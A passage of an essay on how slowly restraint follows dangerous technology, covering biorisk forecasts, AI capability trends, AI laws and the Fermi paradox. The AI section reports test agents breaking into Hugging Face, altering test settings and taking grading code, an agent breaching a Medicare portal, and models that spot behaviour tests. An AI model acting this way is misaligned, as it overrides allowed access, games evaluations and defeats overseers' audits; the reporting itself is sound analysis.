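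Newer surveys cover smaller disasters and nearer dates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most respondents did not expect AI to match them on the test until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025.

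The experts thought that restraint could remove most of the added risk. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus, but at 0.4% with strong protection on AI models and a legal duty to screen DNA orders. These are opinions about policies that no country had fully adopted, so they are not evidence that the policies work.

Forecasters then made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the 2025 trial before they were known. The median guess was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the real figure. Superforecasters guessed 16% and virologists 40%, but the groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance. Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work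 is for a beginner, as the theory of tacit knowledge would predict.

After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five. At first, a quarter of them had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher. Their answers moved closer together once they had seen the trial results and one another's forecasts, so experiments can settle part of this disagreement.

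The historical record does little to settle how large the risk is. If the yearly risk of a deliberate epidemic had been 0.3% since the mid-1970s, the chance of fifty years without one would have been 86%. At 1.5%, it would still have been 47%. Accidents may have a worse record. A flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to one from the 1950s and probably came from a laboratory stock or a vaccine trial. By one estimate, it killed 700,000 people. One such event in fifty years suggests a risk of about 2% a year, well above the median forecast, though a single event is a poor basis for a rate. Scientists and governments still dispute whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory or from animals.

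Even the tournament's disaster would fall well short of collapse. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and most European states survived it. Modern cities are more interdependent and might cope less well with the same losses. The forecasters disagreed most about extinction, for which past cases provide no evidence.

### Dates and damage so far

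| Fact | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|
| Widely available | Unknown; specialists have had growing access since about 2000, and there is no good evidence that novices have it |
| First serious harm | None confirmed |
| Restraint measurably reduced harm | Unknown |
| Damage in between | None confirmed from engineered pathogens; small groups using ordinary germs and toxins made about 770 people ill, of whom five died |

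The lag between this technology and its restraint has not yet begun. Scientists and governments have had limits in place for half a century, which counts against the premise that restraint always comes late. But nobody can say how much the limits have prevented, because the record would look the same if they had done nothing and the difficulty of the work had stopped everyone.

Even a quick response to an attack might be too slow. In a pandemic, governments would not have the twenty years that western Europe took to reduce anarchist violence. In 2020 companies produced Covid-19 vaccines within a year of learning the virus's genetic sequence, faster than any earlier vaccine for a new disease. Even so, the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had killed about 15 million people by the end of 2021.

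## AI systems, 2022 to 2026

The lag between the first serious harm and effective restraint has not begun for engineered pathogens, but it probably began for AI in 2026. OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Less than four years later, some of the company's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into another company's computers during a test. Laws on advanced AI were already in force in Europe and California, but they did not prevent the break-in.

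### How fast the models improve

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, it learns through rewards to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen.

Companies rarely publish their models' pretraining loss, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released it for 13 of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. If this logarithmic scale uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the models' uncertainty about the next piece of text shrank by about 2% a year before February 2026 and has shrunk by about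 14% a year since.

Research may not have sped up nearly that much. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. As a rough illustration, suppose research advanced steadily, but two years of results reached the models only after February 2026. The models would show 1.25 years of progress over the three and a quarter years to February 2026, and 2.75 years over the next nine months. Progress would seem to have sped up more than ninefold, although the pace of research had not changed.

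Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from improvements made after pretraining. It also reports that Toby Ord suspects the recent acceleration is an artefact of measurement, but expresses doubt about this. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indices show no matching break in the trend.

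METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports a newer estimate of about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year, and Mozilla calculates 5.5 months for the leading commercial models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The pace therefore depends on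 which models one includes, but even at the slowest estimate the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year.

AI might also speed up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each one-point rise in a capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% since coding agents arrived, though it seems to be rising. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, so it will not be easy to tell when the gain reaches 15%.

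### How soon everyone else catches up

Small-group access depends most on when someone releases an open-weight model as capable as the best closed one, because developers control who uses closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

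Other measures give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only computer security, where the best open model was GLM-5.3.

| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General index, average for 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
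| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Computer security (Barry) | 6–7 months |

Open models' lag behind closed ones grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Mozilla also estimates that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But the rates may not continue, because part of the open models' gain probably comes from copying methods that the leaders have already found.

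Raschka notes that the leading companies may have had equally strong private models earlier, which would give them more warning than these figures suggest. But governments and the public often don't know what those models can do. In the earlier example of a weapon whose cost halves every year, a society had ten years before a small organisation could afford it, but anyone who rents enough computers can run the best open model within months of the public release of its closed equivalent. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

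### From proposal to force

The EU proposed its AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, which counts against the premise that lawmakers always wait for harm. But acting early caused a different problem, because the first draft sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or marking exams, and a chatbot with many uses did not fit. Lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

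| Restraint | Proposed | Agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Mid-2024 | August 2024, with duties phased in from 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Talks since 2013 | Only an agreement to begin drafting, November 2026 | None |

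The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Its rules for high-risk uses were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Under that proposal, some of these rules would start in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the first draft of the law, and others in August 2028.

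American states moved faster, but their laws require less. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Its replacement, SB 53, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for these reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers.

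New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. In the example of two companies racing, a penalty changed their behaviour only if it exceeded the gain from rushing, and a fine this small will rarely exceed that gain.

The RAISE Act will take effect 22 months after it was proposed. If time horizons double every 5.5 months, the tasks that models can handle will become 16 times as long over that period, or about nine times as long at METR's original, slower estimate. A law that names particular abilities could be out of date before it takes effect, which is a good reason for these laws to regulate how companies manage risk instead.

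The process that needs the most agreement has been the slowest. Since 2013, governments have used a UN forum that works by consensus to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

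The talks on autonomous weapons took 13 years to produce a decision to start writing a treaty, as long as it took to get from the first warning about CFCs to a treaty that cut them. The weapons talks have been slow partly because states that expect to lead in these weapons have less to gain from limits, and a consensus rule lets any one of them delay the rest.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on computer security tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

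METR published its investigation in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI says that on 19 July five agents used other agents' work to run commands on its own research computers, where they changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code.

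Most versions of the argument about small groups assume that somebody wants to do harm. Nobody at OpenAI wanted this attack, and no outsider had to obtain the technology first. The formula for the combined risk from many people, each with a small chance of causing a catastrophe, also assumes that they act independently. Copies of one model in the same situation are far from independent, so a dangerous fault that would occur in one person in a thousand can affect hundreds of agents on the same day.

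OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government learned of it only in September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

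California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case may take years. The break-in also exposed a gap in SB 53, which treats a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A company may therefore not have to report a break-in that hurts nobody. Bennett Moses would recognise the problem of a law that was in place but did not clearly cover what happened.

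In some ways, the response was quicker than in the earlier cases. Outside investigators published a detailed account within weeks, whereas Soviet officials concealed the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak for years. But publicity and a lawsuit do not by themselves mean that harm has fallen.

### What developers hold back

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro still kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

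That result supports von Neumann's observation that useful and harmful techniques are hard to separate. A model that is good at programming will also be fairly good at attacking programs. And because Moonshot published the weights, users can train the model further on whatever the company left out. Still, a company can practise some restraint without falling behind. Moonshot accepted a worse score when its competitors did not have to, and its model remained the best open one on Raschka's list.

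Anthropic and OpenAI showed a different kind of restraint in December 2026, after their models helped to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses, and The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause such research. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), dated 5 December, said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

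Two rivals can agree on secrecy more easily than twenty, as the unilateralist's curse suggests, but their secrecy helps only until others catch up. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs, and supported careful disclosure without a slowdown in research. Prompted by these announcements, Raschka measured how far open models lag and found that the best one was about three months behind. Even if other developers' models took a year or two to repeat the findings, that would be short compared with the time it takes to replace encryption. In 2022 the US government set a 2035 target for moving its own systems to encryption that resists quantum computers.

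OpenAI has also proposed a limit on capability itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the plan, under which companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measures. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, says AI companies had already agreed to set safety standards under the White House Accords and that common limits could help them do so.

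Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on loss would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, or to use the wait to find better training methods. Don't Worry About the Vase adds that losses are hard to compare between companies because their models divide text into pieces differently and learn from different data. A company could therefore cross a limit without its rivals being sure that it had.

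No one knows which loss is dangerous, either. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, people cooperated only when they knew exactly where disaster began. A common limit would give companies a definite number to keep to, but crossing it would not automatically cause a loss, as crossing the threshold did in the experiments, so the companies or a government would have to impose a penalty.

### A century in a decade, or decades of adjustment

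The faster AI changes the world, the more the slowness of these restraints matters. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the computation used to train leading models grows about 4.5-fold a year, and that better training algorithms and improvements made after pretraining each contribute another factor of three. Multiplied together, these come to about 40-fold a year, while total human research effort grows by less than 5%. They argue that once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will grow much faster than it ever has. They compare the effect on decision-making to living through the last century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

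Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products and people's decisions to adopt those products. Each moves at its own pace, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still hold that human and organisational change sets the pace, although they now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also doubt that success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

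If they are right, slow institutions provide some protection. A hospital that takes ten years to trust an AI system with prescriptions cannot suffer a sudden failure of that system in the first year. The delay frustrates regulators, but it also gives them time to see how early users get on. Ogburn blamed slow adjustment for the trouble, but here slow adoption of the technology reduces the amount of adjustment needed.

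Slow adoption reduces some dangers much more than others. Organisations adopt AI slowly because they have to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and avoid lawsuits. An attacker has fewer such obligations and needs the technology to work only once. A company was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so slow adoption by customers could not have stopped them. Attacks that require physical work are harder, as the trial with novice biologists suggested, but many computer attacks require none.

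Slow adoption can favour attackers. A hospital that takes years to adopt new AI tools will also take years to adopt AI defences, while criminals can use an open model the week it appears. Kapoor and colleagues accept much of this. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. Their view gives strong reason to doubt that AI will transform the whole economy within a few years, but weaker reason to discount the danger from small groups.

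### Can AI speed up the response?

If AI speeds up institutions as much as it speeds up technology, the lag between them need not grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools for negotiation, forecasting and advice now, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use them. Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform institutions. AI may find drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years, so they ask whether some testing could be done on computers.

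Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more sceptical, arguing in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that even human-level AI offers no prospect of a bureaucracy without people. The record so far fits their doubts. The talks on autonomous weapons took 13 years because governments wanted different things, and faster drafting would not have changed that. AI seems more likely to help with delays caused by workload, such as reading thousands of incident reports, than with delays caused by disagreement.

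Defence is similarly limited by how quickly security fixes reach users. A published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, which helps attackers until users receive the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users.

Suppose a published fix takes 20 days to reach most users, and attackers once needed 40 days to exploit the flaw it revealed. Most users were protected in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, those users are exposed for 19 days, even if AI also helped the developer write the fix sooner. To protect them as before, the developer has to deliver the fix within a day or keep it secret until delivery. Both may be possible for a browser that updates itself, but they are much harder for hospital equipment or a power station, where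 an engineer may have to test every update.

Speed also doesn't help if the tests become unreliable. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in METR's *Notes*, examined 19 tests of AI models' behaviour and 36 tests of their abilities. They found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake. A model that behaves well only when it detects a behaviour test could pass an audit and still cause harm later. Laws like Illinois's will therefore depend on better tests as well as more frequent ones.

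### Dates and damage so far

| Fact | AI systems |
|---|---|
| Widely available | Late 2022 for chatbots; open-weight models follow the best closed ones by about three to seven months |
| First serious harm | Provisionally July 2026, at Hugging Face |
| Restraint measurably reduced harm | Too early to say |
| Damage in between | Break-ins at several organisations, with no reported deaths; the full cost is unknown |

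The date of the first serious harm is open to dispute. Several families have sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. If those claims are right, the first serious harm came by 2024. Measured from the break-in, the restraint lag had not ended by December 2026 and had lasted about five months, far less than in any earlier case.

The case supports the premise that capability grows quickly, and open-weight models support the premise that it spreads to small groups. The evidence on restraint is more mixed. Europe proposed its law before the technology was widely available, and three American states passed theirs within about two years of the first bills, much less than the half-century Ogburn estimated for workers' compensation. Nobody has yet shown that any of these laws reduces harm. To do so, regulators would need a reliable count of incidents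 over several years. New York's 72-hour reports, which begin in January 2027, could provide part of that count.

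## What our own survival and the silence of the sky can show

Regulators can count AI incidents because people survive to report them, and historians can study the collapse of Rome or Rapa Nui because other societies carried on. Nobody would be left to report the permanent collapse of a world civilisation. Every case from muskets to AI comes from a world civilisation that still exists, so the absence of a final collapse might mean that such collapses are rare, or only that they leave nobody to study them.

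### How survivors can misjudge their luck

If 1,000 civilisations each had a 50% chance per century of destroying themselves for good, about one would be left after ten centuries. Its historians would look back on a thousand years without a fatal disaster and might conclude that their world was safe, when they had only been lucky. This bias is called observer selection.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculated how large the bias could be for natural disasters. Suppose a planet has a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a given million years, and its intelligent species has a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption, and all their species survive. The other 500 have an eruption, and 50 of their species survive. Only 50 of the 550 surviving species, or 9%, find an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50%.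 Their history therefore understates the danger by a factor of 5.5. If no species could survive an eruption, none would find one in its past.

Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history gives no reliable estimate of the risk of events certain to kill everyone. Evidence from outside that history can help with some natural dangers. For example, astronomers can count asteroids as well as craters on the ground.

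Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that long survival is itself evidence of low risk. If the first example included another 1,000 civilisations, each with only a 0.1% chance per century of destroying itself, about 990 of them would last ten centuries, as would the single survivor of the dangerous group. All 991 would have the same clean record, but historians who didn't know which group they belonged to should put the odds at 990 to 1 that it was the safe one.

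The same reasoning works for the eruptions. Suppose 100,000 planets each have a 50% chance of an eruption every million years, and another 100,000 each have a one-in-eleven chance. After 11 million years, surviving species on about 54 of the dangerous planets and 3,900 of the safer ones would find exactly one eruption in their past. A species with that record is probably on a safer planet, so its historical rate of one in eleven needs no correction.

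One objection to these calculations is that they involve many planets, while we have only one, which had to survive for us to study it. Thomas responds by imagining a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. The Martian sees that life on Earth has lasted a long time and sensibly concludes that fatal disasters there are rare. Thomas argues that a person on Earth, who knows the same history, should conclude the same. Thomas admits that this argument relies on a disputed view of how to reason from one's own existence, but it is hard to see what the Martian knows that the person on Earth does not.

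If Thomas is right, the main weakness of the modern record is that it is short. Going 81 years without a nuclear war is only about twice as likely with an annual risk of 0.1% as with one of 1%. The record is stronger evidence against an annual risk of 5%, which would have left less than a 2% chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long.

Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are a much longer record. Thomas cites a calculation that surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the annual risk of extinction is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. That is reassuring about volcanoes and asteroids, but we can learn almost nothing from it about engineered pathogens, because nobody could have made them for nearly all of that time.

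### The Great Filter

Other planets might supply the missing cases. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos where all the extraterrestrials were. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes Michael Hart's 1975 calculation that a civilisation whose probes travelled at a tenth of the speed of light could cover the galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years. The median Earth-like planet in the galaxy is nearly 2 billion years older than Earth, according to Ćirković's *Fermi's Paradox* (2009). Other civilisations would therefore have had plenty of time to reach us, yet we see no sign of any, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

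In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) connects the puzzle to humanity's future. He lists nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilisation that spreads across space, including the first reproducing molecules, complex cells, sexual reproduction and tool-using animals with large brains. Humanity has reached the eighth step. Since nobody seems to have completed the ninth, at least one step must be extremely unlikely, and Hanson calls this barrier the Great Filter.

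The Great Filter's position matters a great deal to us. The observable universe has about 10²² stars. If one star system in 10¹² reached our stage, 10 billion civilisations would have done so. If none of them ever spread, our chance of spreading would probably be no better than about one in several billion. But if only one star system in 10²² reaches our stage, we are probably alone, and we can learn nothing about our future from the silence. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, show how easily the second case could arise, since eleven independent steps, each with a 1% chance, have a combined chance of one in 10²².

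For this reason, Bostrom wrote in *Where Are They?* (2008) that he hoped Mars would turn out to be lifeless. If life had started independently on two neighbouring planets, the origin of life could hardly be the filter, and more of the danger might lie ahead.

The time a step took is little help in judging how hard it was. Hanson imagines someone with an hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks would take on average 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours respectively. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the three hardest take about 12 to 14 minutes each on average, even though the hardest would normally take a hundred times as long as the easiest of the three. Similarly, a planet with observers may have passed an almost impossible step fairly quickly.

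### Civilisations that individuals destroy

Some writers think the filter lies ahead and consists of small groups gaining access to destructive technology. The mathematician Joshua Cooper argues this most directly in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He says that any species able to build rockets has computers and will almost immediately use them to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. The sequence is plausible because the same computers serve both rocketry and genetics, but it also requires that the pathogen can be made, that somebody wants to release it, and that every defence fails.

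*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2019) models the idea with two numbers, one for how deadly a civilisation's biotechnology is and the other for its psychology and society. In the model, a civilisation's expected lifetime is less than one divided by the product of these numbers. This is essentially the earlier formula exp(−*qNT*), in which the average wait for a catastrophe is one divided by *qN*.

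Sotos used PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to estimate the number for biotechnology. Even with optimistic assumptions about psychology, the estimated median survival time of human civilisation was decades to centuries. If half of all civilisations die in each median survival time, only about one in 10²⁴ survives 80 such periods. With a median of a century, the observable universe would almost certainly be empty of civilisations after 8,000 years.

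That result depends on the danger never ending for any civilisation. If one civilisation in a thousand found a lasting defence, one in a thousand would still be alive after 8,000 years, 10²¹ times as many as the model predicts. The human estimate is also doubtful, because a database of publications can show how many people work with a technique, but not how many could make a weapon that kills everyone.

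In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* (2022), the security technologist Bruce Schneier reaches a similar conclusion without a model. He argues that methods of attack develop faster than methods of defence, and that technology will eventually let a small group destroy the species. If people can do it, he writes, "sooner or later they will". He offers this only as a possible explanation of the silence of the sky. But this outcome is not inevitable if the hazard rate falls quickly enough, as it can in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

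### Growth as the filter

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Wim Naudé (2026) blames economic growth instead of murderous individuals. Naudé assumes that an industrial revolution requires six hard steps, among them a large population, enough knowledge, and a shift to smaller families with better-educated children. A statistical test on estimates of world output over the past two thousand years dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700. Naudé compares the growth that followed to a cancer, which kills once it reaches a certain size.

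Predictions of when civilisation will end depend on the method. Those based on physical limits on energy use give less than 400 years, or about 26 years after the invention of an AI far more capable than people. One version of the Doomsday Argument, which treats people alive today as a random sample of everyone who will ever live, gives up to 900 years.

Naudé takes the date of 1700 from data but infers the collapse from the comparison with cancer. If the world economy doubled about every 38 years, as Naudé has it, it would be roughly 1,500 times as large in 400 years. Physical limits might well prevent that, but growth can stop without a collapse. Wilman and colleagues report that if energy use keeps rising by 2.6% a year, waste heat will begin to warm the planet directly by 2250. They also report that a stable population several times larger than today's could live well on the energy from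 solar panels covering less than 10% of the land.

Naudé also takes the fact that the Industrial Revolution happened only once as a sign that it was unlikely. But after British methods began to spread, other regions had little chance to industrialise independently.

### Almost every civilisation would have to fail

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord object in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that even 99% self-destruction would do little to explain the silence. If a million civilisations arose, 10,000 would be left, and a single one that spread could fill the galaxy. Ćirković also argues that self-destruction would need a separate cause on every planet, always with the same result, whereas one burst of gamma rays from an exploding star could sterilise many planets at once.

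Cooper's explanation requires every species to fail, which is harder to believe if their psychologies differ. In the earlier example, where 3 million people have the means to cause a catastrophe, a civilisation's median lifetime would be 2.3 years. With the same technology, a species a thousand times less inclined to mass murder would have a median of 2,300 years, perhaps long enough to settle other planets. Other species might have no individuals who act alone.

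Hanson expects civilisations to spread for much the same reason that people fear small groups. Even if most members of a species want to stay at home, a few can leave. They might settle another world before somebody releases a plague, and a plague on one planet need not reach the next.

Wilman and colleagues discuss a 2024 paper in which Michael Garrett suggests that AI could act as a filter by destroying its makers within 100 to 200 years of their becoming a technological civilisation. This filter faces a different objection. An AI that outlived its makers might be better suited to space travel than they were, in which case their destruction would not explain why the galaxy looks empty.

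### Why an empty sky may be unsurprising

Astronomers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the average lifetime of a civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox comes mainly from using a single best guess for each factor.

They illustrate this with nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2, whose product is the chance of a civilisation at a given star. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than one in 10⁴³. But when the factors vary across their full ranges, 21% of simulated galaxies are empty, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny.

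Sandberg and colleagues then drew at random from published estimates of the real factors. They found about a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. These figures summarise researchers' opinions, which may all be wrong in the same direction. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since Sandberg and colleagues think the chance of life starting on a suitable planet is uncertain by at least 200 powers of ten. They call pessimism about our survival based on the silence "unfounded".

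Earth's history is consistent with either life or intelligence being rare. Wilman and colleagues note that life appeared more than 3.8 billion years ago, fairly soon after the oceans, which suggests that life starts easily. However, the oldest fossils of complex cells are only about 1.8 billion years old, and all plants, animals and fungi descend from a common ancestor. The evolution of complex cells may therefore have been very unlikely. Naudé cites a 2025 paper by Daniel Mills and colleagues, who think intelligent life came late because conditions on Earth did not allow it earlier. If they are right, intelligence may be less rare and more of the filter could lie ahead.

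Our searches could also easily have missed quiet civilisations nearby, because even Earth's present signals would be hard to detect from another star.

### Collapses that end

A civilisation that collapses may recover and get another chance to spread. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (April 2026), Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis simulate ten possible futures over 1,000 years. Each civilisation uses up its resources at a fixed rate and collapses when they run out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for some decades before restarting with part of its original resources.

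One of these societies begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It then lies dormant for 100 years, restarts with 60 units and lasts another 24 years, and it repeats this cycle of dormancy and recovery. It is active for 384 of the 1,000 years. Across the ten futures, the active share ranges from about 38% to 100%, depending mostly on how fast a society uses resources and how much of them it recovers after a collapse.

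Blanco and colleagues chose most of these numbers to fit stories about the future rather than observations. The society in the example is supposed to have a low impact on nature, yet they gave it the fastest resource use of all ten. Every collapse in the model ends in recovery, so the simulation cannot show how likely a permanent collapse is.

They suggest that the sky may be silent because civilisations are inactive much of the time, but an active share of 38% is far too high to explain the silence. If a thousand civilisations existed, about 380 would be active at any moment.

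### How much the silence should change an estimate

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a filter ahead of us stops nearly every civilisation. Suppose also that the sky would certainly be silent if this filter existed or if nobody else had reached our stage, and that otherwise we would certainly have noticed someone. How much the silence should raise the 1% estimate then depends on how likely it was, before considering the silence, that nobody else had reached our stage.

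| Chance beforehand that nobody else reached our stage | Chance of a filter ahead, given the silence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 3% |

The last row uses Sandberg and colleagues' figure for the galaxy. If there is also a 50% chance that we would have overlooked any existing civilisations, the 3% falls to 1.5%. A filter ahead of us need not mean collapse, because travel between stars may be too difficult, or civilisations may last for millions of years without leaving home.

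One theory of observer selection leads to a much more pessimistic answer. It treats a person's existence as evidence that the universe contains many observers like them. That favours a universe in which many planets reach our stage, and the silence would then mean that nearly all of them fail to go further, as Katja Grace concluded in 2010. But the same theory would make people almost certain, before any astronomical observation, that the universe is crowded with observers. Many philosophers consider this a good reason to reject the theory.

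Finding life on Mars that arose independently would make the upper rows of the table more plausible, although intelligence could still be rare. Without such a discovery, the silence justifies adding perhaps a percentage point or two to an estimate of the risk to humanity. Specialists and superforecasters differed by about six points over the chance that a single engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, so evidence from Earth could change the estimate considerably more.
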